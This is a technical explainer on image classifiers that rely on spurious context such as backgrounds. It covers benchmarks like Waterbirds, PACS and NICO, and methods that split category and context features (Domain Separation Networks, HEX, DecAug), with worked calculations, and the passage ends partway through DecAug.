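# Separating category features from context features in neural networks to resist spurious correlation

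## Why classifiers rely on backgrounds, and how this is tested

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a category, such as "cow" or "camel", to a picture. It learns from labelled examples, and ordinary training does not restrict it to the part of the picture that shows the animal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by separating green landscapes from beige ones. A network that does this fails on cows standing on a sandy beach. The link between pasture and cows is a spurious correlation, an association between context and label that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Context here means background, artistic style, viewpoint or any other property of the picture that the label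 does not describe.

Some methods for reducing reliance on backgrounds split the network's internal representation of an image into one part for the category and another for the context. A constraint keeps the parts separate, often by requiring them to be orthogonal, or at right angles to each other. Whether the split helps depends a lot on the test, and the tests differ more than one would expect from the terms they share.

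### Waterbirds and the background-only classifier

A much-used test is a dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto landscapes from another collection: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, puffins, mallards) from landbirds. In the training set 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the counts:

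| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, would get 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95.0%. Its 240 errors would be all the images in the two small cells.

Each cell of the table is a group, which consists of all the examples that share one category and one context. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background-only classifier has a worst-group accuracy of zero, even though its average accuracy is 95%.

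A real network has more to work with than one bit of background. Its backbone, the large part, turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $z$, the representation or feature vector. Its head, a small classifier that is often a single linear layer, reads $z$ and outputs a label. The part of $z$ that encodes the label is the category features (papers also say "core" features), and the part that encodes the context is the context features (or "spurious" features). Ordinary training adjusts backbone and head together by empirical risk minimisation, ERM for short, which looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

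$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Every image has the same weight in this sum, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of it.

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on Waterbirds in several ways. They compared ERM with group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average and needs to know the group of every training image. Their test accuracies, in per cent, were:

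| Training regime | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, to convergence | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass over the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

The averages weight the groups by their share of the training set, so the background-only classifier would score 95.0 on average and 0 on its worst group. After one pass through the training set, the ERM network scores close to this. After full training, it classifies every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still gets 40% of new images in its worst group wrong. It seems to have fitted the exceptions individually without learning the rule that covers them. The same architecture trained with group DRO reaches 86% on its worst group, so the ERM network's errors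 can't be explained simply by the birds being too hard to tell apart.

Arjovsky and colleagues point out that spurious cues, such as backgrounds, are often simpler to detect than the thing of interest, and that training tends towards simple solutions. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) likewise attributes ERM's overuse of the Waterbirds background to a "simplicity bias". In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, $y$ is a million times its cause $x_1$, and $x_2$, an effect of $y$, is at least a million times $y$. A linear model needs a weight of a million to predict $y$ from $x_1$, but a weight of a millionth or less to predict it from $x_2$. Any pressure towards small weights therefore selects $x_2$, the cue that will stop predicting $y$ reliably when conditions change. The ERM results above fit this account, since the strong penalty on large weights cut worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

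Waterbirds is small and artificial, but researchers still use it. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), for example, tests a vision-language model on it, prompting the model to ignore the background.

### Four other datasets

In the Colored MNIST training data, the context feature (colour) predicts the label better than the category feature (digit shape) does. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the handwritten MNIST digits 0 to 4 as 0 and 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. They coloured the digits red or green so that colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from guessing, while a network given only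 grey digits scored 73.0% at test. Colour is the better predictor in the training data, so ERM is not malfunctioning when it relies on it. The only sign that colour is unreliable is that its correlation with the label differs between the two training environments.

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. Sagawa and colleagues use hair colour (blond or dark) as the category and gender as the context. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. ERM reaches 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The correlation was already in the collection and was not created by pasting images together. The context cannot be removed by cutting away the background, because the hair and face belong to the same person.

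PACS has seven categories (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house, person) in four styles (photo, art painting, cartoon, sketch). Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*, assembled its 9,991 images because they found earlier benchmarks, which contained only photographs, too easy. Researchers usually train a network on three styles and test it on the fourth, repeating this until each style has been the test set. Style is a poor predictor of category because all four styles contain all seven categories. PACS is difficult because what a network learns about dogs from photos, paintings and cartoons may not carry over to sketches.

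NICO is a dataset of nearly 25,000 real photographs that He, Shen and Cui (2019) collected from web searches for *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification*. It covers 19 classes of animals and vehicles, with nine or ten contexts for each class. Some contexts are places ("on snow", "in forest") and others are attributes or actions ("white", "eating", "lying"), so the context cannot always be cropped out of an image. He and colleagues intended others to use the dataset to build tests of different severity, and others have done so.

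### Three kinds of test

Papers often report results on these datasets side by side under a single name, out-of-distribution generalisation. The datasets pose three different problems.

Waterbirds, CelebA and Colored MNIST change how often each category appears with each context between training and test. Every pairing in the test set also occurs in training, even if rarely. A method can therefore succeed by giving the rare pairings more weight, as group DRO does, without separating category features from context features.

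A withheld combination is a category and a context that both appear in training, but never together. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) builds such combinations from the NICO dataset. Its training set has dogs on grass and in water, and cats on snow, at home and in the street. In the test set, the two animals swap contexts. A classifier that relies on context will classify a dog on snow as a cat. Reweighting the training images doesn't help, because none of them show a dog on snow. The network has to combine what it learned about dogs with what it learned about snow.

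Leaving one style out of PACS during training tests a different ability, because the test context is entirely new. A network that was never trained on sketches has no context features for them, and it is not obvious how it should cleanly separate category from style when the style is unfamiliar.

NICO can be used for any of the three kinds of test, depending on how it is split. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) reduces it to animals against vehicles in four contexts and tests a change in frequencies. One of its training environments has 400 animals in forests and 400 on grass but only 10 on snow and 10 on beaches, with the numbers reversed for vehicles, and the test set reverses these proportions. *DecAug* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2020) aims to keep the test contexts out of training altogether, so its split tests new contexts, although at least one context, "standing", is listed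 for both training and testing. The split with the dogs and cats is a mixture, because it also tests on sheep at sunset and birds on shoulders, contexts that no animal has in training.

Accuracy on NICO means little unless the split is specified. ERM scores 72.1% on Ye and colleagues' version, which has two classes, and 75.9% on the ten-class animal half of Bai and colleagues' version, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

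### Correlation shift and diversity shift

Differences between training and test data are usually divided into correlation shift and diversity shift. In a correlation shift, the same contexts occur in training and at test, but their relation to the labels changes. In a diversity shift, some contexts occur only in training or only at test. Bai and colleagues drew this distinction, and Ye and colleagues developed a way to measure it. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) still explains the two terms in much the same way.

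For the formal version, let $z$ be the value of a feature that does not determine the label, such as the background, and let $p$ and $q$ be the training and test distributions. Ye and colleagues sort the values of $z$ into a set $\mathcal{S}$, where $p(z)\,q(z) = 0$, and a set $\mathcal{T}$, where both are positive. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \frac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz$$

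Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root keeps a context that hardly ever occurs from counting for much.

$D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ can be calculated by hand for Waterbirds. The definition assumes that the categories are equally common in training and at test, so both kinds of bird get equal weight, and each background has probability one half in both sets. Given a water background, the probability of a waterbird is 0.95 in training. At test it is 0.5, because Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the test set. The absolute differences for the two labels add up to 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9 for each background, so $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ is 0.45 and $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ is 0.

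Deleting the 56 waterbirds on land from the training set makes waterbirds on land a withheld combination. This changes the kind of problem, because a method that relied on giving those images more weight no longer has any to weight. Yet $D_{\mathrm{div}}$ stays at 0, because both backgrounds still occur in both the training and test sets, and $D_{\mathrm{cor}}$ rises only from 0.45 to about 0.48. Correlation shift is a sensible measure of how far the statistics have moved, but its value is almost the same whether a combination is rare or absent.

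On real images nobody can observe $z$ directly. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images and estimate the two distributions over the features it finds. For four of the datasets they report:

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| NICO (their split) | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |

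The estimates are rough. For a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals, the estimated diversity shift is 1.07 ± 0.80, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The ordering is still plausible, and it matters in practice. Ye and colleagues compared fifteen specialised algorithms with ERM and found none that consistently beat it on both kinds of shift. Three did better than ERM on the datasets with mostly diversity shift and worse on those with mostly correlation shift, while two did the opposite. Most of the differences were small. The best score on NICO was 74.3%, against 72.1% for ERM, and on CelebA it was 87.5% against 87.2%. The large gains were on Colored MNIST, where the best method reached 60.2% against 29.9% for ERM under their tuning.

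Tuning can also give methods indirect access to many examples of the rare pairings. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, Ye and colleagues chose settings using validation data that follow the test distribution. The Waterbirds validation set is balanced across backgrounds in the same way as its test set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that a skewed one would make tuning harder and noisier. In a test of withheld combinations, tuning this way would indirectly expose the method to the combinations that were meant to be withheld.

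### Right angles and uncorrelated values

It is easy to take orthogonality for a promise that the two parts of a representation carry unrelated information. It promises no such thing. Imagine an ideal network that describes every Waterbirds image with two numbers: $a$, which is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and $b$, which is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. No split could be cleaner. The training images sit at the four corners of a square:

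```
                 b (context)
                      ^
   184 landbirds      |      1,057 waterbirds
   on water           |      on water
                      |
   -------------------+-------------------> a (category)
                      |
   3,498 landbirds    |      56 waterbirds
   on land            |      on land
```

The axes are orthogonal, which is a property of the network, so moving along one does not move along the other. The values $a$ and $b$ along them can still be correlated, because their correlation also depends on the input images. Here, 95% of the points lie on the diagonal from bottom left to top right, and the correlation between $a$ and $b$ is 0.87. On the test set, where backgrounds are evenly spread, the correlation is zero, even though the network and its axes are the same.

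Two directions $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal if $u^\top v = 0$. The values that a set of images takes along them are uncorrelated if $u^\top \Sigma\, v = 0$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features over those images. The two conditions are equivalent when $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means the cloud of points is round. Training data with a spurious correlation form a stretched cloud, so neither condition generally implies the other.

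Forcing the values to be uncorrelated on such data can spoil a perfect split. For example, if we rescale $a$ and $b$ to mean zero and variance one, keep $a$ as the category code, and use $b - 0.87a$ instead of $b$ as the context code, the two codes become uncorrelated over the training set. But their directions meet at about 131 degrees, and the new context code changes when we swap the bird and keep the background the same. The context code is now entangled, meaning that it responds to both category and context. On test data where $a$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and equally variable, the two codes correlate at −0.66.

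Making category and context features orthogonal does not stop the head from using the context features. In another example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause $x_1$ produces $y$ with some noise, and $y$ produces $x_2$ with noise of variance 1. The two inputs are separate, orthogonal coordinates, but the head still puts more than nine tenths of its weight on the wrong one. If $x_1$ and the noise in $y$ both have variance 10, a least-squares fit gives $x_1$ a weight of 1/11 and $x_2$ a weight of 10/11. At variance 20 the weights are 1/21 and 20/21. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, start their theory from a similar situation, with two blocks of features that correlate almost perfectly in training and not at all at test. When it is known which block generates the label, they discard the other block entirely.

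### What a split has to achieve

Methods that split a representation often train one head to predict the category from one part and a second head to predict the context from the other part. High scores from both heads are weak evidence that the split worked, because both parts could encode the same feature. In the Waterbirds training set, the background matches the bird type in 95% of images. If both parts encode only the background, the context head scores 100% and the category head 95%. If both encode only the bird, the scores are reversed. An orthogonality constraint does not exclude either case, because a network can store the same information along two orthogonal directions.

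A useful split therefore has to keep the category head's answer the same when the background changes and the bird does not, even for pairings that were rare in training or missing from it. Having two heads that predict two labels is not enough. Training labels cannot guide the separation when every category has only one background, because the labels for "which bird" and "which background" are then identical, as Liu and colleagues note. In other cases, we need to ask whether each method's separation produces this stability, on which of the three kinds of test it does so, and whether the stability comes from the separation itself or from something else introduced with it.

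## Early methods: overlap penalties and projection

*Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues, 2016) splits a representation in two for domain adaptation. In this problem, a classifier is trained with labelled images from one collection, or domain, such as computer-drawn traffic signs, and must work on another, such as photographs of real signs, for which there are images but no labels. Three years later, a method called HEX addressed a harder version, in which no images from the new domain are available during training. Both methods are described in terms of orthogonality, but in neither does the term refer to right angles between directions in feature space.

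### Domain Separation Networks

A Domain Separation Network (DSN) has a shared encoder, which turns an image from either domain into a shared code $h_c$, and one private encoder per domain, which turns the same image into a private code $h_p$. The classifier reads only $h_c$. A decoder receives the sum $h_c + h_p$ and tries to redraw the image. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{recon}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{difference}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{similarity}}$$

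The task loss is the ordinary classification loss on the labelled source images. The reconstruction loss is the variance of the pixel errors in the redrawn image, and it keeps the private codes from being empty. The similarity loss makes the shared codes of the two domains hard to tell apart, and it has two versions. The first, taken from Domain-Adversarial Neural Networks (DANN), trains a small classifier to predict the domain from $h_c$, while a reversed gradient trains the encoder to make the classifier fail. The second minimises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between the two domains' shared codes.

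The difference loss is meant to keep the shared and private codes from overlapping:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{difference}} = \left\| H_c^{s\top} H_p^{s} \right\|_F^2 + \left\| H_c^{t\top} H_p^{t} \right\|_F^2$$

The rows of $H_c^s$ are the shared codes of the source images, and the rows of $H_p^s$ are the private codes of the same images. The superscript $t$ marks the target domain. The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries.

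Bousmalis and colleagues tested five transfers between domains. In one, from computer-rendered objects to photographs of the same objects, DANN alone already classified 99.9% of the target images correctly, and DSN with DANN classified all of them correctly. The other four used digits or traffic signs. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended into random crops of photographs, and SVHN of house numbers from street photographs. Accuracies on the target domain in these four transfers, in per cent, were:

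| | MNIST to MNIST-M | Synthetic digits to SVHN | SVHN to MNIST | Synthetic to real signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 56.6 | 86.7 | 59.2 | 85.1 |
| DANN alone | 77.4 | 90.3 | 70.7 | 92.9 |
| DSN with DANN, no difference loss | 80.3 | 89.2 | 80.5 | 91.9 |
| DSN with DANN | 83.2 | 91.2 | 82.7 | 93.1 |
| Trained on target labels | 98.7 | 92.4 | 99.5 | 99.8 |

The difference loss adds only one to three points, and the table of means has no error bars. From SVHN to MNIST, DSN beats DANN by 12 points, but about 10 of those remain without the difference loss, so most of that gain must come from the private encoders and the reconstruction. In the second and fourth columns, the network without the difference loss does slightly worse than DANN, so the whole gain depends on that loss.

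The transfer to MNIST-M comes closest to separating an object from its background. When the decoder receives only the shared code of an MNIST-M image, it outputs the digit without the photograph behind it. But the background crops were random, so no background was correlated with a particular digit. The network had to ignore a new kind of background, but the experiment didn't test whether it could resist a spurious correlation.

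### What the difference loss measures

Each matrix in the difference loss has one row per image and one column per feature. The product $H_c^\top H_p$ therefore has one entry for every pair of a shared feature $i$ and a private feature $j$:

$$\left(H_c^\top H_p\right)_{ij} = \sum_{n} h_{c,i}(x_n)\, h_{p,j}(x_n)$$

The sum is over the images in the batch, the small set that the network processes in one training step. An entry is zero when the two features' lists of values over the batch have a dot product of zero.

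A batch of four images shows how little this has to do with directions in feature space. Take one image from each Waterbirds group, with $a = +1$ for a waterbird and $b = +1$ for a water background, as before:

| Image | $a$ (category) | $b$ (context) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | +1 | +1 |
| Waterbird on land | +1 | −1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | +1 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 |

Suppose one network uses $(a, 0)$ as the shared code and $(b, 0)$ as the private code. Both codes lie along the same axis, and for the first image they are identical. The product is

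$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the loss is 0. A second network stores the category twice, as $(a, 0)$ in the shared code and $(0, a)$ in the private code. Now the two codes of every image are at right angles, but the product is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

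and the loss is 16. Parallel codes get a perfect score and perpendicular codes a bad one, because the loss responds to whether values rise and fall together across the batch.

This is arguably the better property for keeping information apart, because it catches the second network's duplicate. But it catches only linear duplicates. If a shared feature takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 on four images and a private feature is its square, 4, 1, 1 and 4, the sum of products is −8 − 1 + 1 + 8 = 0. The penalty is therefore zero even though the shared feature completely determines the private one. If the batch holds only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, then $a = b$ throughout, and even the ideal split, $(a, 0)$ and $(0, b)$, gets a penalty of 16.

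The printed formula does not subtract averages, so strictly it measures correlation only for features with mean zero. The released code does subtract them. *《Domain Separation Networks》代码剖析*, a Chinese-language walkthrough, reproduces the function, which centres each feature over the batch, rescales each image's code to length one, and stores the product as "correlation_matrix". *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026), which still uses DSN as a baseline, centres and rescales in the same way. Bousmalis and colleagues used 32 images per domain, which also makes the estimate noisy. Two unrelated features will typically show a correlation of around 0.18 in either direction by chance.

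### HEX

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, dropped the target images and domain labels. They instead assumed that texture is superficial and that a classifier should not depend on it.

To capture texture, Wang and colleagues started from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a technique from the 1970s. The image is first reduced to 16 shades of grey, and the matrix counts how often a pixel of shade $k$ has a neighbour of shade $l$ in a given direction. The resulting 16-by-16 table describes the grain of the image and very little of its layout. They built a trainable version and tested it on a mixture of four digit datasets. In one setting, a simple classifier using its output identified the source dataset 73.8% of the time (chance is 25%) and the digit 16.1% of the time (chance is 10%). With features from an ordinary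 one-layer network, it identified the dataset 68.6% of the time and the digit 44.7% of the time. So the descriptor captures mostly texture and a little digit shape.

HEX feeds the main features $h$ and the texture features $g$ into the same final layer $f$. It computes the class scores three times, replacing one set of features with zeros where needed:

$$F_A = f([h, g]), \qquad F_G = f([0, g]), \qquad F_P = f([h, 0])$$

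During training the network is scored on

$$F_L = \left(I - F_G (F_G^\top F_G)^{-1} F_G^\top\right) F_A$$

HEX uses least squares to regress each column of $F_A$ on the columns of $F_G$ across the images in the batch, and keeps the residual, which is the part the texture scores cannot predict. At test time, the network uses $F_P$ without projection.

Each of these matrices again has one row per image, and one column per class. On the four-image batch, simplified to a single column, suppose the full scores mix category and context, $F_A = a + b = (2, 0, 0, -2)$, and the texture scores are $F_G = b$. Then $F_G^\top F_A = 4$ and $F_G^\top F_G = 4$, so $F_L = (a + b) - b = a$. The projection has removed the background exactly. The matrix that did it, $I - \tfrac{1}{4}bb^\top$, has four rows and four columns, one for each image. The new score of the first image is

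$$\tfrac{3}{4}(2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(0) - \tfrac{1}{4}(0) + \tfrac{1}{4}(-2) = 1$$

which depends on the other three images in the batch. A projection that removed a direction from feature space would multiply $F_A$ from the other side and could treat each image alone, at test time too. HEX also needs more images in the batch than there are classes, since otherwise $F_G^\top F_G$ has no inverse or the projection leaves nothing. If every bird in the batch stands on its usual background, $F_A = 2a$, $F_G = a$ and $F_L = 0$, so the category goes out with the texture.

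The experiment most similar to Waterbirds used animated faces with seven expressions, pasted onto seven backgrounds. Wang and colleagues varied how strongly background and expression were correlated in the training and validation images, but made them independent in the test images, so the methods were tuned without access to the test conditions. As the correlation rose, most methods lost accuracy, while HEX and an adversarial variant with the same texture features stayed fairly stable.

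In a second experiment, it is less clear that the projection caused HEX's good results. Training digits 0 to 4 carried one filter pattern, training digits 5 to 9 another, and the test digits a third. HEX did well, but so did a network with the texture branch and no projection. HEX did have a clear lead in the hardest case.

On PACS, with AlexNet (an older image network) as the backbone, average accuracy rose from 67.0% with plain fine-tuning to 70.2% with HEX. The adversarial variant reached 69.5%, DSN 67.3%, and a combination of three AlexNets 70.3%. The gain from HEX was 6.6 points on cartoons and 0.2 on photos. Wang and colleagues had difficulty training AlexNet directly with HEX, so they fine-tuned it first and then used HEX only to train the top classifier. The PACS result therefore does not show that the projection can change what a backbone learns.

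Ignoring texture can also lower accuracy. In a test with 31 kinds of office object, HEX raised accuracy on shop photographs from 11.2% to 14.7%, but lowered it from 40.5% to 34.3% on pictures from an SLR camera and from 40.0% to 37.8% on webcam pictures. Wang and colleagues point out that the SLR and webcam pictures share backgrounds, so a classifier trained on one set benefits from using the background when tested on the other. This explanation is reasonable, but they made it after seeing the results.

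### What each method needs

DSN needs unlabelled images from the place where the classifier will be used, so in its original form it can't be applied when that place is unknown. This requirement also makes any test on withheld combinations harder to interpret, because unlabelled photographs of dogs on snow would put that combination in the training set. Bousmalis and colleagues also used some target labels, 1,000 in each digit transfer, to tune all the methods, because they found no reliable way to tune without them. DSN also needs a private encoder for every domain, and *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) argues that with many target domains, each of these encoders would need its own large dataset.

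A deeper limitation is that DSN separates what two domains share from what is specific to each, which may not separate category from context. For example, if the source is the Waterbirds training set and the target is its balanced test set, both contain water and land backgrounds, so DSN can treat the background as shared. If each bird type and each background were as common in one set as in the other, a shared code containing only the background would satisfy the similarity loss as well as one containing only the bird.

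HEX needs no target images, but its users must know the nuisance in advance and have a descriptor for it. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) object that fixing the type of bias beforehand limits a method to that type. A texture descriptor is little help when the context is a person's gender, as in CelebA. It also covers the whole image, so it captures category features such as feathers as well as context such as grass. Wang and colleagues report slightly worse performance on ordinary MNIST for a similar reason. They also warn that the texture branch can learn something useless, in which case HEX reverts to the baseline.

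### Comparisons with ERM

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, ran HEX and ERM in the same set-up. They used a ten-colour version of Colored MNIST, and Corrupted CIFAR-10, in which each of ten kinds of object usually appears with one kind of image damage, such as frost. In the test sets every pairing was equally common. Accuracies in per cent were:

| Training images with the usual context | Colored MNIST, ERM | Colored MNIST, HEX | Corrupted CIFAR-10, ERM | Corrupted CIFAR-10, HEX |
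|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6 | 70.4 | 45.2 | 21.7 |
| 98% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 30.2 | 17.8 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 52.0 | 22.7 | 16.6 |
| 99.5% | 35.3 | 41.4 | 17.9 | 15.4 |

HEX helps on Colored MNIST when exceptions are very rare. It is worse than ERM at every level on Corrupted CIFAR-10, even though the nuisance there is texture, which is where HEX should work best. One possible reason, illustrated by the four-image batch, is that when nearly every image has its usual texture, the texture scores predict the category, so the projection removes category information. HEX may also have been poorly adapted to these datasets. *RC2020 Report* (2021), an attempt to reproduce a related method, left HEX out of its comparison because it found no public implementation for its settings.

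The best-known common protocol is DomainBed, from Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They trained 45,900 networks to compare ERM with eight other methods on seven datasets, hiding one domain at a time. They ran neither DSN nor HEX. They did run DANN and MMD, the two similarity losses from DSN, here without target images, so that each could only align the training domains with one another. They also ran CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across domains. The averages over all seven datasets depend on how one chooses the settings:

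| Settings chosen on | ERM | DANN | MMD | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 67.2 |
| Each training domain in turn, left out | 63.8 | 61.2 | 64.7 | 63.9 |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 69.1 |

None of the eight methods beat ERM by more than a point on average under any of the three rules. On the Colored MNIST environment where the correlation between colour and label reverses, ERM and the eight methods all scored between 10.0% and 10.5% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using held-out images from the training domains. When they used images from the test domain instead, ERM reached 30.0% and MMD 50.2%.

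ERM scored 85.7% on PACS under the first rule, against the 70.2% published for HEX. DomainBed used a ResNet-50 and HEX an AlexNet, so the gap is not evidence against the projection. But the 3.2 points that HEX added to its own baseline are few compared with the almost 19 that plain ERM gained from a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning together.

Later results are mostly similar. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives averages over five of the datasets of 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL, but cautions that averages alone can hide real differences between methods. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) cites PACS figures from DomainBed of 85.5% for ERM, 84.6% for MMD and 83.7% for DANN. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ERM with better tuning beat all the recent specialised methods on DomainBed.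 Apart from Colored MNIST, these benchmarks mainly test new contexts, so their rankings don't show how well a split representation would handle familiar contexts in combinations withheld from training.

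## DecAug: separating features by making gradients orthogonal

Bai and colleagues designed DecAug for training images labeled with both a category and a context. The method separates category features from context features, then distorts the context features during training so that the classifier learns not to depend on them. Unlike DSN and HEX, DecAug uses right angles between directions in feature space. Each direction is a gradient, the direction in which changing an image's features raises a loss fastest.

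### Two branches and one angle

The backbone $g_\theta$ turns an image $x_i$ into a feature vector $z_i$, which two small networks, or branches, then read. The category branch computes the category features $z_i^1 = f_{\theta^1}(z_i)$, and a head $h_{\phi^1}$ predicts the category label $y_i$ from them. The context branch computes the context features $z_i^2 = f_{\theta^2}(z_i)$, and a second head predicts the context label $c_i$. Each branch has an ordinary classification loss:

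$$\mathcal{L}_i^1 = \ell\big(h_{\phi^1}(z_i^1),\, y_i\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_i^2 = \ell\big(h_{\phi^2}(z_i^2),\, c_i\big)$$

Let $\mathcal{G}_i^1$ and $\mathcal{G}_i^2$ be the gradients of these two losses with respect to the shared features $z_i$. DecAug adds the penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{orth}} = \left( \frac{\mathcal{G}_i^1}{\|\mathcal{G}_i^1\|} \cdot \frac{\mathcal{G}_i^2}{\|\mathcal{G}_i^2\|} \right)^2$$

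This is the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 0 when they are at right angles and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions.

The reason for the penalty comes from a first-order approximation. If we move the features a small step $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the category loss fastest, the context loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_i^2(z_i - \eta\,\mathcal{G}_i^1) \approx \mathcal{L}_i^2(z_i) - \eta\; \mathcal{G}_i^1 \cdot \mathcal{G}_i^2$$

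When the gradients are orthogonal, the last term is zero, so the step doesn't change the context loss. Likewise, a step that reduces the context loss doesn't change the category loss. This holds only for small steps, because the gradients change as the features move.

Unlike DSN's difference loss, DecAug's penalty is computed on one image at a time. This gives DecAug an advantage on correlated data. When every bird in the batch stands on its usual background, DSN penalises even the ideal split. DecAug's penalty for that split is 0, because a category head that uses only $a$ and a context head that uses only $b$ have perpendicular gradients, however strongly $a$ and $b$ are correlated.

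### Perturbing the context instead of discarding it

One might expect the final classifier to read only the category features, but in DecAug it reads both parts. During training, DecAug first shifts the context features in the direction that makes the context harder to recognise:

$$\tilde z_i^2 = z_i^2 + \alpha_i\, \epsilon\, \frac{\mathcal{G}_i^{\mathrm{aug}}}{\|\mathcal{G}_i^{\mathrm{aug}}\|}, \qquad \mathcal{G}_i^{\mathrm{aug}} = \nabla_{z_i^2}\, \ell\big(h_{\phi^2}(z_i^2),\, c_i\big)$$

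The number $\alpha_i$ is random, between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ sets the maximum length of the shift. A third head $h_\phi$ then predicts the category from the two parts joined end to end, $[z_i^1, \tilde z_i^2]$. With $\mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{concat}}$ for the loss of this third head, the full objective for one image is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{concat}} + \lambda^1 \mathcal{L}_i^1 + \lambda^2 \mathcal{L}_i^2 + \lambda^{\mathrm{orth}} \mathcal{L}_i^{\mathrm{orth}}$$

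The classifier therefore always has access to the context, but it should learn to put little weight on it because the context is unreliable during training. The shift requires a context label, which test images don't have, so at test time the classifier presumably uses the context features unchanged.

How well this works depends on $\epsilon$. Suppose the context features are the single number $b$, which is +1 for water and −1 for land, and the context head reads it correctly. The gradient then points towards the other background, so a water image gets the value $1 - \alpha\epsilon$ and a land image gets $-1 + \alpha\epsilon$. If $\alpha$ is uniformly distributed, there are three cases:

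| Maximum shift | Values for water images | Values for land images | Can the classifier tell the background? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon = 1$ | 0 to 1 | −1 to 0 | Yes, from the sign |
| $\epsilon = 2$ | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | No |
| $\epsilon = 100$ | −99 to 1 | −1 to 99 | Yes, nearly always, but with the sign reversed |

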